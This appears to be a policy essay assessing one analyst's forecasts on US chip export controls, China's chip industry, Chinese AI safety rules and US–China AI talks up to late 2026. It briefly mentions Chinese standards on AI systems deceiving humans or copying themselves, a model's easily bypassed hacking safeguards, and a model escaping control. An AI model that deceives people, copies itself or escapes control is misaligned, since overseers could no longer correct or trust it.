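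Many Chinese companies rented chips in data centres abroad, which US rules on physical exports did not prevent. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company with close ties to China, bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent out to Alibaba and others, according to Grunewald's *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026). US authorities also suspect Megaspeed of smuggling. Grunewald estimated that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together "probably make up almost half of China's AI compute".

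If he is right, a forecast of Chinese chip production covers only some of the chips Chinese developers can use. Surveys that count chips by location have the same problem. Epoch AI's 2025 count of large AI clusters put about 15% of the computing power in China and 75% in the US, but it covered only a small part of the world's clusters and counted rented chips in the country where they were located.

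### The rules after 2023

Huang's forecast assumed that the US would keep its controls up to date. The October 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), relied on two measures, total processing performance and performance density. Total processing performance is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Performance density is that total divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its total processing performance is 148 × 16 = 2,368. Its area is 814 square millimetres, which gives a performance density of 2.9.

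| Nvidia chip | Total processing performance | Performance density | Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 3.4 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 4.8 |

The rule covered every data-centre chip with a total of 4,800 or more, which was just below the A100's total. It also covered weaker chips with a total above 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a total above 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia had designed the H20 to fall just short of both of these lower thresholds. The rule did not limit memory bandwidth, so the H20 could have more of it than the H100.

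The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, as Becher described in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. It also declined to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that the Biden administration had issued in January 2025. In December 2025 Trump went much further and said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. The H200's processing performance is more than three times the threshold at which the 2023 rule began to apply.

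The next month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into the rules, replacing a presumption that licences would be refused with case-by-case review. The conditions in the Federal Register capped a product's shipments to China at half of what its maker shipped to American users. The head of the bureau also pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people quoted in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

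China then held up the chips. In July 2026 the number of licensed buyers was growing, but deliveries were still negligible (Li, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, 2026). Beijing let in the first H200s in August, but most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). By November several large internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, and around 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

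The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter to 25 October, which would be $4,000 per chip for 600,000 chips, a small fraction of the price of an H200. Either most of the chips were not in those sales or the Hong Kong figure is too high. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without giving a reason that the company had stopped these shipments and had no current plans for more.

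The US government had changed direction again the day before. Tang reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) that a new rule targeted the renting of American chips abroad and required overseas data centres serving Chinese companies to identify their end users. Johnson reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) that chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil would need new licences, which companies had 90 days to obtain. Nanos and colleagues wrote that Nvidia had reportedly told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to the Southeast Asian countries. It is too early to know how much rented compute Chinese companies will lose.

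All this weakens Huang's estimate of China's domestic chip production less than his forecast that a chip shortage would hold back the largest Chinese training runs. Domestic production depends on the machines China can buy, and the US never reopened sales of EUV machines. But the shortage forecast also depended on imports, and the US did not keep tightening controls as he had assumed. For much of 2026, Beijing, not Washington, kept the H200s out. His shortage forecast partly came true, but for a reason he had not given, so he should get less credit for it.

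### Did the controls backfire?

Critics of the controls argue that they sped up the industry they were meant to hold back. Chinese AI companies preferred Nvidia's chips while they could get them, so domestic manufacturers had few customers whose orders could help them improve. After the ban, those companies turned to domestic suppliers. James described SMIC as having a captive AI market thanks to sanctions, and Chinese customers provided 90.8% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

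Huang's account supports the common argument that China wanted its own chip industry long before the export controls. He dated the large-scale push to 2015 and the Made in China initiative. Since then, three rounds of a national investment fund, the Big Fund, had put in more than $100 billion, and provinces and cities had added their own funds. Some of these investments went very badly, and Wuhan lost between $2 billion and $8 billion on one chip company. Huang said its founders included a man who may have been an alcohol dealer and another who had only a primary education.

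China's push for self-sufficiency began before the controls, but the controls may still have made it faster or better directed. Huang says that the third round concentrated more explicitly on self-sufficiency and that Huawei was trying to build EUV machines to get around the American rules. Both suggest that the controls had some of the effect critics describe. The restrictions on chips give SMIC more customers, but the restrictions on machines make it harder for SMIC to serve them. Since 15 chip designers are competing for SMIC's capacity, the shortage of machines seems to be what limits it.

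Beijing's treatment of the H200 makes it doubtful that selling China more American chips would now reverse its move to domestic ones. Observers quoted by Global Times called that move irreversible whether the US tightens or relaxes its controls. Global Times is a state newspaper and has reasons to print that, but Beijing did hold back H200s that Chinese companies wanted when they were short of compute. It is much harder to know what Beijing would have done in 2022, before the ban.

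## What became of his hopes for Chinese AI safety rules and US–China agreements?

Huang hoped that China's AI safety standards would become legally binding and that the US and Chinese governments would talk regularly about AI's dangers. In September 2026, the two governments belatedly agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents, but they did not agree to limit what either country builds. The rules China had made binding by the end of 2025 mostly concerned content and labelling, not the dangerous abilities that worried Huang.

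### Three ways out of a race

Huang told 80,000 Hours that the US and China risked being stuck in a prisoner's dilemma. In the table below, each country either develops AI carefully or rushes. The numbers are invented. Higher is better, and the US result comes first.

| | China is careful | China rushes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **US is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **US rushes** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China is careful, the US gets 4 by rushing and 3 by being careful. If China rushes, the US gets 2 by rushing and 1 by being careful. The US does better by rushing either way, and so does China, so both rush and get 2 when they could have had 3 by both being careful.

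Huang's three ways out were a secure American lead, coordination (linking AI to other issues and checking on each other), and a believable promise to share the benefits.

To see how tying issues together helps, suppose the two governments also agree on tariff cuts worth 2 points to each, which they cancel if either one rushes. Each country now gets 5 when both are careful, while a country that rushes against a careful rival still gets 4, so it no longer gains by cheating. But a country that expects its rival to rush should still rush, because it gets 2 by rushing and only 1 by being careful. If p is the chance that the rival is careful, being careful is worth 5p + (1 − p) on average and rushing is worth 4p + 2(1 − p). Being careful is better only if p is above one half. Inspections can raise p, so linking issues works much better with verification.

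A promise to share the benefits could work even without a tariff deal. Suppose a country that rushes ahead of a careful rival gives that rival 1.5 of its points, leaving both with 2.5. Rushing against a careful rival then yields less than the 3 from mutual care, and staying careful against a rival that rushes yields more than the 2 from rushing too, so being careful is best whatever the other side does. But a country that has just won has little reason to keep its promise. Huang suggested the US build credibility early by helping poorer countries get access to AI and use it.

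One objection to pursuing all three at once is that the US keeps its lead partly by denying China chips, and a government that refuses to sell chips will struggle to persuade anyone that it plans to share what the chips produce. To Beijing, an American effort to stay far ahead also looks a lot like rushing.

Huang argued that the US should use its lead to negotiate commitments that would still hold "if the gap ever closes". The gap shrank to months before any such commitments existed. He also pointed out that Cold War rivals had cooperated. One of his examples was the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The experiment is good evidence that bitter rivals can let each other's inspectors in. But the two superpowers were roughly equal in nuclear arms by then, so it offers little evidence about whether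 a country trying to stay dominant can get the same deal.

### Safety rules inside China

Huang was optimistic about Chinese regulation because much of the regulatory system already existed. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator and censor, had issued enforceable rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI. Their main purpose was to control information, but he thought the reviews they required could also serve safety. The Communist Party also has its own reasons to fear accidents, and he cited the political damage from Chernobyl and Covid. But the rules left a large gap because they applied only to models offered to the public, not to those that companies were still training or using in their own labs.

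Huang said a national AI law was "looking like it's going to pass in China at some point", unless the government backed off for fear of slowing the industry down. Two groups of Chinese scholars had already circulated drafts. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed an AI bill in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but dropped it from the plan for 2025, and China ended that year without a comprehensive AI law. Instead, the legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, adding an article that supports AI research and calls for better risk monitoring and safety supervision.

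Huang forecast a Chinese law "at some point", which set no deadline, but by 2026 his warning about cold feet had described events better than the forecast had. One of his reasons for expecting a law had also weakened. He thought it would hold China back little because Chinese companies were not at the frontier, but by 2026 they were close enough for strict rules to hold them back much more.

He was also hopeful about technical standards. TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, had told AI providers to "pay special attention" to whether their systems could deceive humans or copy and modify themselves. The committee also mentioned hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Huang said making such standards enforceable was "very much within reach".

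Some standards did gain force. Since September 2025, a mandatory standard has required labels on AI-generated content. A national standard on the security of generative AI services followed that November. It is officially voluntary, but regulators rely on such standards when deciding whether a company may offer a chatbot to the public. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2024 and revised a year later, deals more directly with weapons and loss of human control, but it is only guidance. Huang was right about the mechanism, but the parts of it that became binding were closest to what the CAC already regulated.

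Huang judged how seriously a government takes extreme risks by whether it would give up some growth to reduce them. Asked if Chinese officials had sent any signal of that kind, he said "I don't think so", and added that few people elsewhere had either. He had seen only talk, and some of it was weaker evidence than he suggested. He attributed to China a July 2023 speech to the UN Security Council about humans having given superintelligence no reason to protect them, but the speaker was Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences whom the Council had invited as an expert.

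### A safety institute and company pledges

Huang recommended that China set up a counterpart to the American and British AI safety institutes, perhaps under one of its ministries. The institute would coordinate safety rules at home and give foreign governments a point of contact.

Chinese researchers launched the China AI Safety and Development Association in February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit. It is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It gives foreign institutes a point of contact, which is about half of what Huang asked for, but it can't order a company to test a model or stop a release. Those powers remain with government agencies whose responsibilities overlap. Huang said officials at several of them had each claimed that their agency was the lead AI regulator.

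He also wanted Chinese companies to sign an expanded version of the voluntary commitments American companies had made to the White House, and to adopt responsible scaling policies. A company with such a policy says in advance which dangerous abilities would make it add protections or stop deploying a model.

Zhipu had agreed to something close to this two months before the interview. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it and 15 other companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed a domestic set of commitments that covered safety testing and transparency. On paper, companies did much of what Huang recommended.

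Neither set of pledges is legally binding, and Zhipu's record shows that signing guarantees little. After signing, the company released GLM-5.3 with hacking safeguards that were easy to get past. It is hard to say whether Zhipu broke its promise, because each company chooses its own thresholds. Moonshot weakened the hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is stronger evidence of commitment because it made the product worse at something. But Moonshot could reverse that decision with its next model.

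Unofficial "track two" dialogue, which Huang helped to run, has a similar limit. He praised the 2023 Ditchley statement, in which scientists from China and the West called on companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and described it as "a commitment, or at least a will". "Will" is more accurate, since the scientists did not control the budgets. Huang's better argument for these meetings is that they spread ideas and introduce people. Some of the scholars drafting China's AI law attended them, and participants can later take a worked-out proposal into government. He thought the Brookings Institution's long-running talks with Chinese experts had made good progress on military AI, a subject the two governments have since taken up.

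### The end of the honeymoon

Huang said in July 2024 that the US and China were in "somewhat of a honeymoon period" on AI because they had not yet worked out how it affected their core interests. He worried that they would keep holding talks for their own sake until the talks lost their substance.

The two countries showed goodwill in 2024, each backing the other's resolution on AI at the UN General Assembly. In May, officials met in Geneva for the first talks between the two governments devoted to AI. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the talks produced no joint statement. In November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement gave neither side a way to check on the other, and neither was known to want to hand over that decision anyway.

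The early goodwill then faded, much as Huang had feared. US Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit in February 2025 that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", and the US declined to sign a declaration that China signed. In July, China proposed a new international organisation for AI cooperation. The same week, the White House published a plan that called for countering Chinese influence in such bodies. The Geneva talks did not resume that year.

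### The agreements of 2026

At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi agreed to start a new round of AI safety talks (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). By then Chinese models were only months behind American ones, which gave Washington more reason to talk. On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. They did not discuss chip export controls (Stanciuc 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

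China's commerce ministry described this round as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The same negotiators were discussing tariffs, but the two governments have not tied the issues together in the way Huang suggested. Neither has made the tariff cuts depend on how the other develops AI, and they left out chips, the trade issue most closely connected to AI.

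Xi then visited Washington, where the two sides agreed to set up the incident channel and hold another exchange in the autumn. Their official texts, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical. The American text uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI", because Trump dislikes the usual term, and it promises the next exchange "by" November instead of "in" November. Both describe the purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits. The two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

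It is unclear whether officials held a separate round of the dialogue in November. In a speech before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, Bessent said the meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The leaders met on 19 November and discussed AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on minimum guardrails, but this is weak evidence of a deal, and Trump's public position is evidence against one. In Shenzhen he opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

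The clearest result from Shenzhen concerns military AI and comes from Bessent's account the next day. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he gives two versions of what was agreed, and they don't mean the same thing. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and in the other, no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved.

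The first version would seem to rule out Huang's example of an autonomous weapon that reacts in a tenth of a second, because no human can take part in a decision that fast. The second would allow it, as long as a person had ordered the operation. Neither government has explained how the understanding will work, as Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The understanding is much broader than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but also much vaguer.

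### Does each side now know whom to call?

Huang's main long-term goal was continued dialogue, so that the two sides would "know who to call" when something went wrong. Their agreement to have an incident channel is the closest thing to a direct success for him. But two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

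Even if each government names a contact, the other side may not answer. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence chiefs and Beijing refused. An AI channel also relies on governments reporting their own accidents, and a country whose model has escaped its control or helped an attacker may not want to tell its main rival. It is most likely to call when the damage is about to spread across the border anyway, which is also when a call would be most useful.

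The September agreement sets no limits on AI and requires no inspections, and the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development, as *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted. The agreement therefore leaves the rewards for rushing in the payoff table unchanged. It might make each side a little more confident that the other is being careful, but the verification Huang wanted, such as checks on whether a country is training models above an agreed threshold, would increase that confidence much more.

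Supporters don't claim that the talks do more than this. The former US officials in Chow's article argued that the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and weaknesses. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contact suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". Huang also argued for this, because relations between the two countries are volatile and their leaders' moods change.

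Sceptics can point out that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails while his officials discussed them, as Roytburg (2026) described in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department also tightened its chip rules, which analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) saw as a test of the détente. Bessent himself said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American labs to stay ahead.

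The new chip rules also count in Huang's favour, though, because the leaders still met and reached an understanding on military AI. The US can clearly restrict China and talk to it at the same time when the talks involve only small concessions, such as naming the people who will answer an AI alert. Letting the other side's inspectors into a data centre would be a much larger concession, and nobody yet knows whether China would agree to that while the US is trying to keep it short of chips.
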